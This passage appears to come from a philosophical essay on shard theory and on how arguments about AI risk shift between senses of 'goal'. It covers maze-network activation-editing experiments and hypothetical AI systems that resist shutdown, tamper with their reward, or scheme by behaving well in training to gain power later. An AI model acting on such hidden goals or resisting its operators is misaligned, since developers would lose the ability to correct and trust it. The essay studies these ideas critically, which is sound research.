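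Udell's large shards are far more sophisticated. In one example, a student turns down the best law school offer for fear of becoming more selfish there. Udell's explanation is that the student's other shards foresee that the selfish shard would get a lot of reinforcement at that school, so they block the plan while they still can. An agentic shard, one that pursues an outcome strategically across contexts, can also work around simpler shards. Udell thinks that if the shards negotiated perfectly, they would together resemble a utility maximiser, with each shard supplying one term of the utility function.

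A baby's juice shard cannot keep the baby out of the playroom to stop toys from strengthening a rival shard, because it would have to represent the rival and predict how playing would affect it. The widely accepted claim that reward strengthens habits gives little support to the idea that shards outwit each other. Lang makes a similar point by presenting the claims about shards as a tower, in which each claim rests on the one below it and is more speculative.

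### Origin as part of the definition

Under Pope and Turner's definition, whether something is a shard depends partly on how it formed. Suppose an engineer built an artificial baby with an exact copy of the juice shard's circuit. The baby would reach for the same pouches, but the circuit would not, strictly speaking, be a shard, because no reward shaped it. A newborn's sucking reflex fails the definition for the same reason. Turner's later definition does not mention origins, and the engineer's circuit meets it.

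Lang found a further difficulty. If the baby happens to kick just before the juice arrives, the brain may strengthen the kick along with the reaching, even though the kick did nothing to bring the juice. Lang defines shards as computations that were useful in steering towards reward, so the kick is not part of one, although it arose in the same way as computations that are. Udell expects such accidents to fade or survive as minor tics, since they don't bring reward reliably. While they last, though, someone who examined the baby's brain without knowing its history might be unable to tell them apart from the juice shard.

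The history condition also matters for language models. GPT-OSS-20B's attraction to keys influences its moves on many grids, so it fits Turner's later definition fairly well. If the model acquired this attraction by learning to predict text, reinforcement produced it only in a broad sense. Udell uses the word that broadly, treating learning from fixed examples as a special case of reinforcement learning, but is less confident about what the theory predicts for language models.

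### Made of shards, or well modelled that way

Chan divides the theory into nine theses, which in paraphrase are:

1. Agents consist of shards, or are well modelled as if they did.
2. Most shards concern things in the agent's picture of the world, such as juice, and not raw sensations or reward.
3. Active shards bid for plans in ways that reinforcement learning has shaped.
4. The reward function is a poor description of what a trained agent pursues.
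5. Agentic shards will take control.
6. An agent's values depend heavily on the path its training took and relatively little on the network's design.
7. Designers can reliably shape the final values by choosing what to reward and when.
8. Researchers need not treat goal misgeneralization as a separate problem, because they can aim directly for good values.
9. The theory is a good account of how human values form.

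Several of these could be true even if there were no shards. For example, someone might accept that the reward function describes a trained agent badly and still think that the agent pursues one goal in every context. The long first part of Lang's list of the theory's claims also doesn't use the word "shard".

In Chan's wording of the first thesis, agents are "(well modeled as being) made up of shards". The bracketed words make this a claim about which description works, whereas without them it would be a claim about what is inside the agent. A sound engineer can accurately model a recording of one violin as a sum of pure tones, but the violin does not contain a separate device for each tone. Similarly, a parent might predict a baby well by assuming one influence towards juice and another towards company, even if a single tangled computation produces everything the baby does. Conversely,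 a brain could consist of thousands of interacting shards, and "the baby is thirsty" might still predict more than any list of shards a parent could use.

The claim about modelling is also too easy to satisfy as it stands. Chan remarks that one can cut almost any agent's policy into fragments, including the policy of a perfectly rational agent. Lang's addition formula makes this exact:

1. Take any policy, and sort all the situations it could face into groups, such as those in the kitchen and those in the bedroom.
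2. Define a kitchen fragment that contributes, for each action, the logarithm of the probability the policy gives it in the kitchen, and contributes 0 to every action elsewhere.
3. Define a fragment for each other group in the same way.
4. In any situation, only one fragment contributes anything, and the formula turns its contributions back into the policy's own probabilities.

So every policy whose probabilities are all above zero is a sum of context-dependent influences, and if reinforcement trained the policy, it also shaped every fragment. This parallels Shah's proof that every policy maximises some utility function. The decomposition works for an expected-utility maximiser as well as for a baby, so shard theorists need a restriction, just as coherence theorists do. Chan takes one from the theory itself, that different shards care about different things. If the kitchen and bedroom fragments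 serve the same aim, they are not two shards. But applying this restriction requires finding out what each fragment aims at, which the notion of a shard was supposed to help with.

### Chan's complaints and the replies

Chan's main complaint is that shard theory has no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding an agent's shards from a description of the agent. The theory also leaves open what form the bids take, how much weight each one carries and how the planner combines them. Chan agrees that researchers should model agents in more detail than the picture of a single rational maximiser allows, but doubts that shards are the right level of analysis, partly because Chan would not know how to identify one in a neural network or by introspection.

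Turner has accepted part of this criticism, and Lang reports that Turner thinks it may have been a mistake to call shard theory a "theory". But Turner maintains that it makes informal predictions. Suppose an agent trains in mazes where the exit is red and always somewhere in the right half. Turner expects it to learn both a tendency to go right and a tendency to go to red things, and to act competently on whichever fits the situation. Someone who expected the agent to use a single search for the exit in every situation would predict something different. Udell points out that the theory is also constrained because a shard can respond only to features the network can detect, so not every behaviour can have a shard behind it.

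Turner's candy example also suggests a reply to the demand for precision. If countless sets of rules would all amount to valuing candy, perhaps the concept of a shard has no sharp boundary. That seems reasonable, since people can agree that a mountain is there while disagreeing about where it ends. But they can agree because they have a way of looking for mountains. Chan wanted a similar way of looking for shards, and recommended searching for them in small agents like the ones Langosco and colleagues had trained.

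### Editing the maze network

A team that Turner supervised published such a search in March 2023. The team used the maze network, which had been trained with the cheese always near the top-right corner, and studied its behaviour first. Before the project, Turner had used shard theory to predict that whether the mouse went to the cheese would depend on the straight-line distance to it as well as the number of steps, and it did. Straight-line distance would have no such effect on an agent that discounted the cheese only by the number of steps. The strongest factor, however, was how close the cheese was to the top-right corner. In one maze the mouse went four squares out of its way for cheese, but in another it did not go two squares out of its way for cheese that was further from the corner.

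This fits the idea that a shard is most active in situations like those where reward once strengthened it. The idea fits less well with another result: with the other factors held fixed, the mouse was more likely to choose the cheese when the fork was further from the corner. Mini and colleagues write that they had expected the opposite and don't fully understand this result. They also withdrew their first description of the network as a contest between a "cheese shard" and a "top-right corner shard", because it had led them to dismiss as exceptions the mazes where the mouse went to neither the cheese nor the corner.

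They then looked for where the network represents the cheese's location. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. They moved the cheese and found 11 channels in this layer whose positive values moved with it.

To test whether these channels affect behaviour, Mini and colleagues ran the network on one maze but replaced the activations of the 11 channels with those from a second maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the swap should change the mouse's behaviour only when the cheese is in a different place in the second maze. In 200 mazes, the swap changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork 40 per cent of the time when the cheese positions differed and 11 per cent when they matched. The channels therefore carry mainly the position of the cheese, but also something else.

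When the researchers set the activation at a single position in channel 55, one of the 11, to +5.5, the mouse often ignored the cheese and went to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure this effect, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct route there. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited only channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels.

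These figures are probabilities for individual moves, not rates of reaching the target. If every move on a ten-step route has a probability of 0.647, the mouse has about a 1.3 per cent chance of making all ten, although it may wander off the route and still arrive. Targets far from the usual path to the top-right corner were harder to reach. Moving the real cheese to a square attracted the mouse more strongly than any of the edits did, so the network must have other mechanisms for finding cheese that the researchers did not identify.

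Another edit used the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the same maze, which the researchers call the cheese vector. When they subtracted it at every step, the mouse became much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the fork. Using random numbers of similar size instead made its behaviour incoherent. Adding the cheese vector had no effect. In a follow-up, Turner made a similar vector for the top-right corner by comparing a maze with a version whose passages reached higher. Adding this vector drew the mouse to the corner, and subtracting the cheese vector at the same time still weakened the pull of the cheese. But subtracting the corner vector did not make the mouse avoid the corner. Researchers have since steered language models by adding vectors in a similar way.

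### Motivation or belief

One reader of the March write-up asked why anyone should call channel 55 part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese, when it could encode where the mouse believes the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change that belief, and the channel tracks the cheese's position.

The team replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for the part of the computation that draws the mouse to a target, which follows the cheese if there is any. Moving the target is then one way to change the motivation. The team added that any motivation must ultimately consist of operations that are not themselves motivations, so each operation will look like mere bookkeeping when examined alone.

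The general point is right, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the experiments could still have changed one kind of component and not another. If someone convinces a baby that the juice is behind the sofa, the baby crawls there with the same desire as before. Most of the results likewise fit a change in something like belief rather than desire. The cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was in the same or nearly the same place, which suggests that subtracting it hides cheese at that spot. If it removed an interest in cheese, it should work wherever the cheese was. Adding the vector did nothing, as one would expect if the network was already fully detecting the cheese. In some mazes, though, the edited mouse behaved differently from a mouse in a maze without cheese, so a failure to detect cheese is not the whole explanation.

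In the behavioural sense of "goal", the edits add little to the tests in unedited mazes, which had shown that the mouse goes to the cheese in some mazes and not in others. An observer who takes the intentional stance can describe the edited mouse as still wanting cheese but having a false belief about where it is. The edits are most informative about goals in the mechanistic sense, because they show that the network contains a structure that represents where the cheese is and causes moves towards that place. The researchers also found a vector that attracts the mouse to the corner, but they did not identify channels that represent the corner.

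The study therefore supports the existence of a shard in Turner's sense of an influence on decisions. It supports the historical definition less directly, because the researchers studied a finished network and inferred from the training set-up which computations reward had strengthened. It provides no evidence of negotiation. Mini and colleagues say they still want to understand how the circuits interact to produce a decision, and the interaction might be nothing more than the simple addition in Lang's formula. The network also has no memory from one step to the next and sees the whole maze at once. A system that remembers, makes long plans and can notice its own habits might combine its influences quite differently.

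### What a testable definition would need

Such a definition would need a method that lets different researchers find roughly the same shards in the same network. Picking out channels by eye was a reasonable start, but it missed some of the machinery for finding cheese, and it would not work in a network with billions of weights.

The definition must also exclude some cases, and the kitchen and bedroom fragments show that a network can pass a loose test whatever its internal structure. Dennett's account of real patterns suggests a stricter test. A list of shards should be much shorter than a full record of the policy, and it should predict new behaviour better than an equally short description with a single goal. If "wants juice when a pouch is in sight, and company otherwise" predicts a baby's behaviour no better than "wants comfort", there is no reason to posit two shards.

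Interventions should separate a shard from the rest of the network. Removing the juice shard should stop the baby from seeking juice in many situations, while the baby can still reach for toys and enjoys company as much as before. The baby should also still recognise juice, such as by looking towards the pouch when a parent names it. Otherwise the edit may have removed a perception rather than a motivation, as the cheese vector seems largely to have done.

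Shard theorists also have to decide whether a shard's origin is part of its definition. If it is, researchers should be able to predict an agent's shards from its past rewards before they look inside it. For example, a baby who has only had juice from red pouches in the kitchen should reach more readily for red pouches, and more readily in kitchens. If origin is not part of the definition, the engineer's copy counts as a shard, and experiments could refute the claim that reinforcement produces shards.

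To show that shards negotiate rather than just compete, researchers would need evidence that one shard's effect on behaviour depends on a prediction of what another shard would do. For example, a baby who forgets a game on seeing juice has two competing influences. If the baby instead stays out of the kitchen during the game because seeing juice would end it, those influences may be negotiating.

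## Arguments that change the sense of "goal" midway

Evidence for a shard in one sense can be weak evidence for a shard in another, and the same holds for goals. An argument that mixes the senses can look valid when it isn't. An example is "A feather is light, and nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark." The first premise is true only if "light" means "not heavy", and the second only if it means "pale". Philosophers call this mistake equivocation. Five arguments about trained AI systems may equivocate on words such as "goal", "want" and "care". An extra premise could repair each of them, though some of these premises are much more plausible than others.

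### From finishing long tasks to resisting shutdown

Soares's 2023 essay on long tasks ends with a warning that a capable AI will treat an attempt to shut it down as one more obstacle. Set out in steps, with the sense of "want" marked, the reasoning is roughly:

1. To finish a long task in a world full of surprises, a system has to keep turning back towards its target after each setback. (No wanting yet.)
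2. A system that does this wants its target. (Behavioural sense, by definition.)
3. A shutdown would keep the system from reaching its target. (Behavioural sense, if the target stays the same when someone tries to shut the system down.)
4. A system that wants something works around whatever stands in its way. (A much stronger behavioural sense, or a mechanistic one.)
5. So a system that can finish long tasks will try to work around a shutdown.

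The sense of "goal" changes when "obstacles", which at first meant problems within the system's tasks, starts to include the system's own operators. Suppose a language model with tools is repairing a program and copes with a missing file, a failed test and a full disk. Then the operator tells it to stop. The instruction is an obstacle if the system's target is a working program, but if the target is whatever the operator currently asks for, the system achieves it by stopping. A system with either target would have dealt with the earlier problems in the same way, so success at the repair does not show which target it has.

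Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected along these lines in the comments. If a model responds to a request for X with good strategies for getting X, and adjusts them when something goes wrong, then it wants X by Soares's definition. But then people can change what it wants by changing the prompt, whereas arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control or test what an AI wants. Christiano thought most of the argument's force came from "equivocating between definitions of want".

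Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher, replied that the definition of wanting should not include an inability to control the want. On Kokotajlo's reading, the essay first establishes that ability at long tasks goes with wanting, and how visible and controllable the wants will be is a separate question. The essay's title doesn't mention "hidden uncontrollable wanting". Kokotajlo agreed that a system would be very safe if it wanted only what its prompt told it to want and people could see what it wanted.

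Christiano answered that language models already want things by this definition, so it was unclear what Soares meant by saying they showed little sign of it. Kokotajlo treated wanting as a matter of degree, which a suitable prompt, further training, or a program that runs the model in a loop can each increase. This is a good defence of the claim that systems that finish long tasks want something. But Kokotajlo concedes Christiano's main point, because he gives no support for the step from wanting something to resisting shutdown.

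Soares offers some support for that step by also claiming that the AI's target need not be the one its developers trained it for or asked for. If so, a new prompt might not change the target. But Soares says this claim is "supported here by even less argument" than the first, and relies mainly on the comparison with human evolution.

The exchange also raised the question of whether the network itself has to want the distant outcome. Soares had argued elsewhere that nobody can write out a full plan for a complicated project in advance. A plan for 30 experiments with two possible results each would need over a billion branches, and an unexpected result may also require new concepts. Something therefore has to reason as the results come in. One commenter accepted this but pointed out that people can ask an AI at each stage which action looks best. In the commenter's example, an AI works on a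 six-month project while a human reviews each hour of its work and rates how promising the actions look. If this training makes the AI want anything, it may be a good rating for the current hour. The project still gets finished, much as a company can carry out a ten-year plan with employees who think only about this week's assignments.

In that arrangement, the human and the AI together want the long-term outcome in the behavioural sense, but the AI alone may not. The commenter conceded that the arrangement might work less well than an AI trained on final results, though feedback on final results is hard to collect when each project takes months.

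The argument needs the further premise that the network itself steers towards an outcome that stays the same when its instructions change, and that it treats interference by its operators as a setback. How plausible this is depends on the training. If developers reward only finished work and never interrupt the system, a policy that would ignore an order to stop scores as well as one that would obey, so training does nothing to remove it. This makes the premise possible but does not make it probable. If developers often interrupt the system during training and reward it for stopping, the premise is less plausible, although the system could still have learned to stop only in situations that resemble training. Kokotajlo and the commenter agreed that a lot of reinforcement learning would make a system's wants harder to see and control than those of a model that mostly imitates people and follows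 a prompt.

### From "training selects for reward" to "the system cares about reward"

People who worry that an AI will tamper with its own score often start from the way reinforcement learning works:

1. Reinforcement learning makes actions more probable if they brought in more reward than expected. (A fact about training, with no goal in it.)
2. So training selects for networks that collect a lot of reward. (Behavioural sense at most, and only in training situations.)
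3. So the trained network cares about reward. (Mechanistic sense, or behavioural in every situation.)
4. So if it finds an unintended way to get reward, such as altering the record of its score, it will use it.

Turner's slogan "reward is not the optimization target" is a denial of the claim that the network cares about reward. The objection starts from what the reward does in the equations. In a simple version of reinforcement learning, the algorithm changes each weight w by

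Δw = η × A × ∂ log π(a | s) / ∂w

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the action a it took in situation s, and η is a fixed step size. A, the advantage, measures how much better the outcome was than the algorithm expected.

Suppose that a single weight w controls whether a mouse turns right at a fork, with probability 1/(1 + e^−w). At w = 0 the probability is 0.5, and the derivative in the formula is also 0.5. The mouse turns right and receives a reward of 1. The algorithm's predicted reward was 0.5, so A = 0.5. With η = 1, the weight rises to 0.25 and the probability of turning right rises to 0.56. If the reward had been 10 and the prediction 5, the weight would have risen to 2.5 and the probability to 0.92. The reward affects how far the weight moves, but the calculation doesn't require the mouse to observe or represent the reward.

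Turner thinks the word "reward" encourages the mistake, because in ordinary English a reward is something its recipient wants. If researchers had called the number a "reinforcement signal", fewer people might have assumed that a trained system would seek it. Turner gives the example of an OpenAI program that learned to steer in circles in a boat-racing game. Training had directly strengthened the circling, so the program is no evidence that a system will form a desire for reward and act on it in some new way, although people cite it as a warning about AIs that will one day decide to pursue their own reward.

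Turner also doubts that training selects for the greatest possible reward even in training situations. A glitch in the video game StarCraft might give a player a million points for one exact sequence of 300 actions. Even with only two actions to choose from at each step, a program would have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ sequences to try, so it would almost certainly never find the right one. Gradient descent cannot strengthen an action that the program never took. The trained program would play good StarCraft but collect a tiny fraction of the available reward.

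Chan defends a more careful version of the selection argument. A network trained on one game can earn its reward by pursuing something that merely correlates with it, such as the right-hand wall in CoinRun. As developers train an AI on more kinds of task, fewer things correlate with the reward in all of them, so networks that pursue an imperfect substitute will lose out to networks that pursue a representation of the reward itself. More generally, Chan claims that people who select hard enough for doing well at X should expect agents that care about something like X. An AI selected for human approval, for example, might seek approval even where a better-informed human would not have given it. Chan argues only that people should take seriously the possibility that the agent cares about exactly X, not that it must.

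Turner replied that selection arguments often prove too much, and that one has to know something about the mechanism to see where they fail. One can ignore the mechanism only when the selector can observe differences in the trait it selects for. A gardener who keeps the seeds of the tallest plants can ignore genetics because the plants' height is visible. Gradient descent has no access to what a network would do outside training, so it can't select directly for networks that would pursue reward there.

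Chan's argument suggests a mechanism but leaves a gap. Suppose that a network trains on both CoinRun and the cheese maze, with the coin and the cheese placed at random. Neither "go to coins" nor "go to cheese" earns full reward in both games, so training selects against each as a sole aim. But a network that goes to coins in one game and cheese in the other does earn full reward, and shard theorists expect this kind of network. Chan's argument counts against it only if, as tasks multiply, a collection of separate goals becomes harder to learn than a single concept of reward that covers every task.

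So the argument also needs the premise that the network forms a concept of reward, and that decisions based on this concept work better than decisions based on the things that usually accompany reward. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain of thought agents* argues for a similar premise. Smarter networks may represent reward correctly, as an abstract concept, while simpler ones represent only the sights and events that go with it. Some humans seem to pursue reward for its own sake, as when they look for something fun to do. If this happened in AI systems, shard theory would describe them well up to a certain level of intelligence and badly above it.

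This premise is more plausible for a system that knows how its developers score it than for a mouse in a maze. But a system can understand reward without wanting it. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who models the brain as a learning system guided by a simpler steering system, gives the example of a person who has never taken cocaine and avoids it because they know it would be addictive. An AI with similar foresight might avoid experiences that would teach it to crave its own reward signal. Byrnes also points out that programmers will change the training when they see a system cheating.

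When "goal" is used in the same sense throughout, Turner and Chan differ mostly over probabilities. Turner gave a 2 to 5 per cent chance that trained agents would decide primarily on the basis of reward or something very close to it, and about a 60 per cent chance that reward would have at least some weight of its own in their decisions. Chan thought it quite likely that AIs would seize power and tamper with their reward by default, though "nowhere near inevitable".

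### From counting goals to expecting a hidden one

A schemer, in the sense Carlsmith uses, is an AI that behaves well in training because this will help it gain power later, for purposes its developers would reject. One reason to expect schemers is that there seem to be so many possible ones:

1. An AI that understands its situation could behave well in training with almost any long-term goal, because good behaviour would serve that goal. (A goal here is any outcome that someone could describe.)
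2. Only a few of these goals are ones the developers would approve of. (The same sense.)
3. So most of the goals that fit good behaviour in training are hidden, unwanted ones. (The same sense.)
4. So training will probably produce an AI with a hidden, unwanted goal. (Mechanistic sense.)

Anyone can keep adding goals to a list, as Byrnes does with one that starts with aardvarks and abacuses. But a schemer must have something inside it that represents the hidden outcome and guides its plans, including the plan to hide it. The behavioural sense of "goal" doesn't capture this, because during training a schemer reliably brings about what its developers want. The argument therefore shifts from goals that people can list to structures that training can build, and assumes that training is about equally likely to build any of them.

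Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, challenge this assumption with a parallel argument whose conclusion is known to be false. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. A rule that matches all 992 examples can give any of those sums for each of the remaining 99,999,008 pairs, so there are 19,999^99,999,008 such rules. Nearly all of them get nearly all the other sums wrong. The network learned to add new pairs correctly, although by the counting argument it should have memorised the examples and failed on everything else.

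Networks that memorise the training examples and fail on new ones do exist, so their absence can't explain why ordinary training produces networks that do well on new examples. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which researchers rewarded networks for bad answers on examples outside the training set. These networks scored almost perfectly on the training examples and little better than chance on new ones. Many had weights close to those of an ordinarily trained network that got 98.5 per cent of new examples right. Ordinary training avoids the bad networks even though they are nearby, so the rule it produces is not a random draw from the rules that fit the training examples.

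They object that the counting argument depends on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to all possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities it gives depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the edge, and a straight line drawn at random across the circle. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if one picks its two endpoints at random on the edge, 1/2 if one picks a random distance along a radius and draws the line at right angles there, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random inside the circle. Counting possible goals raises the same difficulty, because the answer depends on whether one counts sentences, computer programs or settings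 of a network's weights.

#### The replies

Carlsmith agreed that the counting argument is not rigorous but defended a "hazy" version of it with an example. Bob went to a restaurant on Saturday, and his town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and a single Indian one. Someone who knows nothing about Bob's tastes should think it quite likely that he had Chinese food. Suppose they then learn that Bob played golf last week, although the town has 1,000 cinemas and only 100 golf courses. Counting would have given the wrong answer about his leisure, but this hardly shows that he avoids Chinese restaurants. Likewise, the fact that networks generalise shows that training is more likely to produce some rules than others, but not that it is more likely to produce honest systems than schemers.

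Carlsmith would accept evidence that the property that makes networks generalise also makes schemers less likely, but he wants to know what the property is. Training might favour networks that behave alike on familiar and unfamiliar examples, but a schemer pursues the same goal in both. Training might also favour simplicity, but some people expect a schemer's goal to be simpler than the goal its developers intended.

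Evan Hubinger, another defender, accepts that counting rules is a mistake and says one should count settings of the weights instead. Suppose a network's weights were 100 on-off switches. A simple rule that needs 20 of them in particular positions leaves 80 free, so 2⁸⁰ settings produce it. A complicated rule that needs 60 leaves 40 free, so only 2⁴⁰ do. A random setting is about a trillion times more likely to give the simple rule than the complicated one, so this way of counting correctly predicts that networks will often generalise.

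Byrnes applies the same idea to goals. A specification that contains "the goal is" and leaves the rest blank is shorter than one that also includes "helpfulness". If the blank is filled with whatever happens to be in memory, the system gets a random goal, and nearly all random goals are unwanted. So a preference for simplicity need not favour the intended goal. But the example assumes from the start that the system has a goal slot and a planner that can use whatever the slot contains. It therefore assumes a mechanistic goal, which a list of outcomes could not supply.

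Wentworth suggests that a network might learn such a planner because doing so would save space. One general search method that takes the problem as an input could need less space than separate methods for many kinds of problem, just as learning addition takes less space than memorising sums. If so, goal slots would arise for the same reason that networks generalise. Wentworth doubts, with low confidence, that general search would save space in current designs, and expects most of the danger to come from AI systems built differently. Hubinger and Turner agree that nobody understands the relation between a network's weights and its behaviour well enough to carry out the count over weights.

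A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out that moving the coin in a few training levels fixed the problem in CoinRun. A vast number of strange rules would also have fitted those levels, but the network learned roughly the intended one. This is good evidence against the idea that a system trained on a few distinguishing cases will end up with an arbitrary goal that happens to fit them. Byrnes replied that this is little evidence about schemers, because a CoinRun network cannot understand that it is in training and pretend to like coins. If a system can do that, every training level is compatible with every goal. Byrnes added that counting would provide negligible evidence if there were independent reasons to think such scheming was not a realistic possibility.

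The extra premise the counting argument needs is therefore that training produces a system that understands its situation and plans around a long-term goal, that the goal can vary without affecting the system's performance in training, and that training doesn't favour acceptable goals strongly enough to outweigh their small number. Carlsmith's argument starts from a system that already pursues some goal and understands its situation in detail. The hazy version is a reason for concern about such a system, but not a reason to expect that training will produce one. On how strongly training favours some goals, *Counting arguments in AI safety* offers a comparison with evolution in its comments. Only a tiny fraction of the possible sets of DNA that would produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produced legs repeatedly. The essay concludes that counting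 provides some evidence, but less of it the further the count is from how people actually train AI systems.

### Whether "no goal slot" means "no goal"

Belrose and Pope had anticipated one way to rescue the counting argument. The philosopher Michael Huemer suggests applying the principle of indifference only to whatever is most basic in an explanation. If an AI's goal were more basic than its behaviour and explained it, the principle would apply to goals but not to behaviours, and the parallel with the addition network would fail. Belrose and Pope therefore attack the view that goals are more basic, which they call goal realism. They defend goal reductionism, according to which talk of goals is a way to classify patterns of behaviour. They write, "There is no true underlying goal that an AI has". They think the AI learns many context-dependent heuristics, which people may or may not find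 it useful to sum up as a goal.

The first of their several arguments is that a fully separate goal slot is inefficient. A system with one has to keep knowledge and skills that would be useful for any goal, and it cannot take shortcuts that work only for the goal it has. Training a whole network for one task usually works better than assembling it from separate reusable parts. This is a good reason to doubt that ordinary training produces a perfectly clean slot. But a network can represent an outcome, and act because of that representation, without keeping it in a separate part. Wentworth also points out that evolution worked on whole organisms and still produced separate organs, so training a whole network does not rule out separate parts inside it.

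The second argument involves an imaginary hospital planner. A language model proposes N plans for an operation, a classifier estimates how likely each one is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest score. The system seems to have the explicit objective of avoiding lawsuits. But if N is enormous, the winning plan will probably exploit the classifier's errors, for example by having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. It is unlikely to be a scheme to blackmail the hospital, because the classifier learned from ordinary medical plans, which would not lead it to give such a scheme an extreme score.

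This example counts strongly against moving directly from the mechanistic sense of "goal" to the behavioural one. A system can search for plans that score well on an internal measure without being good at achieving the outcome the measure is named after. Wentworth largely agrees, though he expects training to push a system's internal goals towards things that exist in the world. Internal objectives are still relevant, because someone who knew about the classifier could predict the endless cleaning, which they couldn't do from the system's sensible plans for small N alone.

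Belrose and Pope's third example is a frog that snaps at flies. Where nearly every small black dot is a fly, "it wants flies" and "it wants black dots" describe the same snaps. The philosopher Jerry Fodor concluded that natural selection could not explain what the frog aims at. Belrose and Pope answer that there is no precise inner aim to explain, and that evolution and training need only produce the right behaviour in the situations a system is likely to meet. Wentworth calls this correct but very incomplete. If someone starts flicking black pellets at the frog, it matters a great deal whether the frog eats them, and its past snaps at flies don't show whether it will. This is the same problem as in the example of the mouse, the cheese and the corner, and it arises whether or not anyone believes in precise inner aims.

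In a footnote, they add that an agent's goal cannot change unless its behaviour would change in some possible situation, and they take this as a sign that behaviour is more basic than goals. But a network's behaviour in a given situation cannot change unless its weights or internal activity change. By the same reasoning, the network's internal workings are more basic than its behaviour, and those workings might include a representation of an outcome. Wentworth makes the related point that someone who wants to explain goals in simpler terms can use internal mechanisms just as well as behaviour.

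One of the two later defended the focus on behaviour by pointing out that the equations of reinforcement learning directly raise the probability of some actions and lower that of others. The equations do this only by changing weights, as the mouse at the fork shows. In a real network, the same weights also affect what the system does in situations that never came up in training, and the equations alone do not specify how.

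The argument moves from "no goal slot" to "no goal" if its denial of any "true underlying goal" is taken literally. Carlsmith's counterexample is someone who books a flight to New York because they want to go there. The traveller represents the destination and works out how the ticket will get them there, and this representation helps explain the booking whether or not the traveller's brain has a goal slot. In a later comment, one of the essay's authors wrote that they had not meant to deny that some AIs would be well described as having goals, and that the attack on goal realism was a fallback argument for readers who still accepted some form of the principle of indifference. On that more modest reading, the attack works fairly well, because doubts about goal slots are a reason not to treat every goal on a list as equally likely. Concluding that there is no goal would require the further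 premise that only a separable goal counts as a goal in the mechanistic sense, which the New York example makes hard to accept.

### From context-dependent parts to a whole without a goal

A reader who accepts the description of networks as collections of heuristics may draw a further conclusion from it:

1. Training has given the network many heuristics, each of which is active only in certain contexts. (Mechanistic sense.)
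2. None of them represents an outcome and pursues it across all contexts. (Mechanistic sense.)
3. So the network as a whole pursues no unified goal. (Behavioural sense.)

The sense of "goal" can also change when an argument moves from a system's parts to the whole system. Consider a delivery robot with three rules. If its battery is low, it heads for the charger. If it is carrying a parcel, it heads for the address on the label. Otherwise it heads for the depot to collect the next parcel. Each rule applies only in its own context, and none of them represents the outcome in which every parcel has arrived. But if the battery rule takes priority over the parcel rule, the robot will deliver every parcel in the depot from almost any starting point, and it will resume its deliveries if someone carries it to another street. Delivering the parcels is therefore its goal in the behavioural sense.

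Now suppose the robot has the same rules but no priorities, and at each step it picks at random among the rules that apply. If its battery is low and it is carrying a parcel, with the charger to the west and the delivery address to the east, it may move back and forth until the battery runs out. Only the way the rules combine has changed, so a list of the rules can't show whether the robot as a whole has a goal.

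The inference from parts to whole also fails when the parts are unified. The three company directors who voted on plans X, Y and Z each had a consistent ranking, but their majority preferences were circular.

Coherence theorists can accept that a network is messy inside. In *What I mean by alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all*, Soares expects that once an AI can find actions that force the future into a narrow range of outcomes, it will be reasonable to describe it as pursuing some objective, more or less and most of the time, even if its insides are still a mess. Soares guesses that a clean internal design, with something like a goal slot, will come only later, when the AI is far more intelligent than humans and won't let anyone touch the slot. Evidence that today's networks consist of heuristics is therefore compatible with this prediction but doesn't support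 it.

Shard theorists can also accept that the parts may add up to an agent. One commenter on Chan's summary of the theory argued that an agent's ability to pursue goals comes from its shards acting together, since the systems it uses to plan, evaluate and act are all made of shards. Belrose and Pope allow for this when they say that people may interpret a collection of heuristics as having a goal. It is a mistake to treat the fact that a system is such a collection as evidence that no such interpretation will work.

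The missing premise is that the heuristics combine so that the system heads for different outcomes in different contexts, with nothing to correct the difference. This is sometimes true, as with the maze network, which goes to the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others. But Mini and colleagues found that out by watching the mouse at thousands of forks, and they could not have inferred it just from the presence of several influences in the network. GPT-OSS-20B was attracted to useless keys in some contexts and still reached the goal square in nearly every run of that test, so a stray heuristic can exist alongside a main goal without replacing it.

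In situations like those in training, the premise is often implausible. Reinforcement learning rewards the combined result of all the heuristics, so if two of them regularly conflict, the robot delivers fewer parcels, and training adjusts one or the other until they are compatible. But if the robot never had a low battery while carrying a parcel in training, nothing settled which heuristic should take priority. The best place to look for disunity is therefore in situations that combine contexts training kept apart.

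## Disagreements that end once the sense is fixed

Two people can each use "goal" consistently but mean different things by it. They may then argue for years about something they agree on, even though neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

### A test for verbal disputes

*Verbal Disputes* (Chalmers, 2011) takes an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the trunk between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "going round" means being to the north of it, then the east, the south and the west. He doesn't if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it, because the squirrel faces him the whole time. Everyone agrees where the man and the squirrel were at each moment, so separating the two meanings ends the dispute.

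Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some word means. People often can't define the words they use, so he proposes a test that doesn't depend on definitions. They give up the word and try to say what they disagree about without it. For disputes about what an AI system wants, the test could go like this:

1. Bar the disputed word and its synonyms. If the word is "goal", then "want" and "aim" have to go too.
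2. Ask each side to restate its claim in other words, specifying which system it means, in which situations, and whether the claim concerns outcomes, predictions of behaviour or internal structure.
3. Look for a statement that one side accepts and the other rejects, and that would settle the original argument if they came to agree on it.
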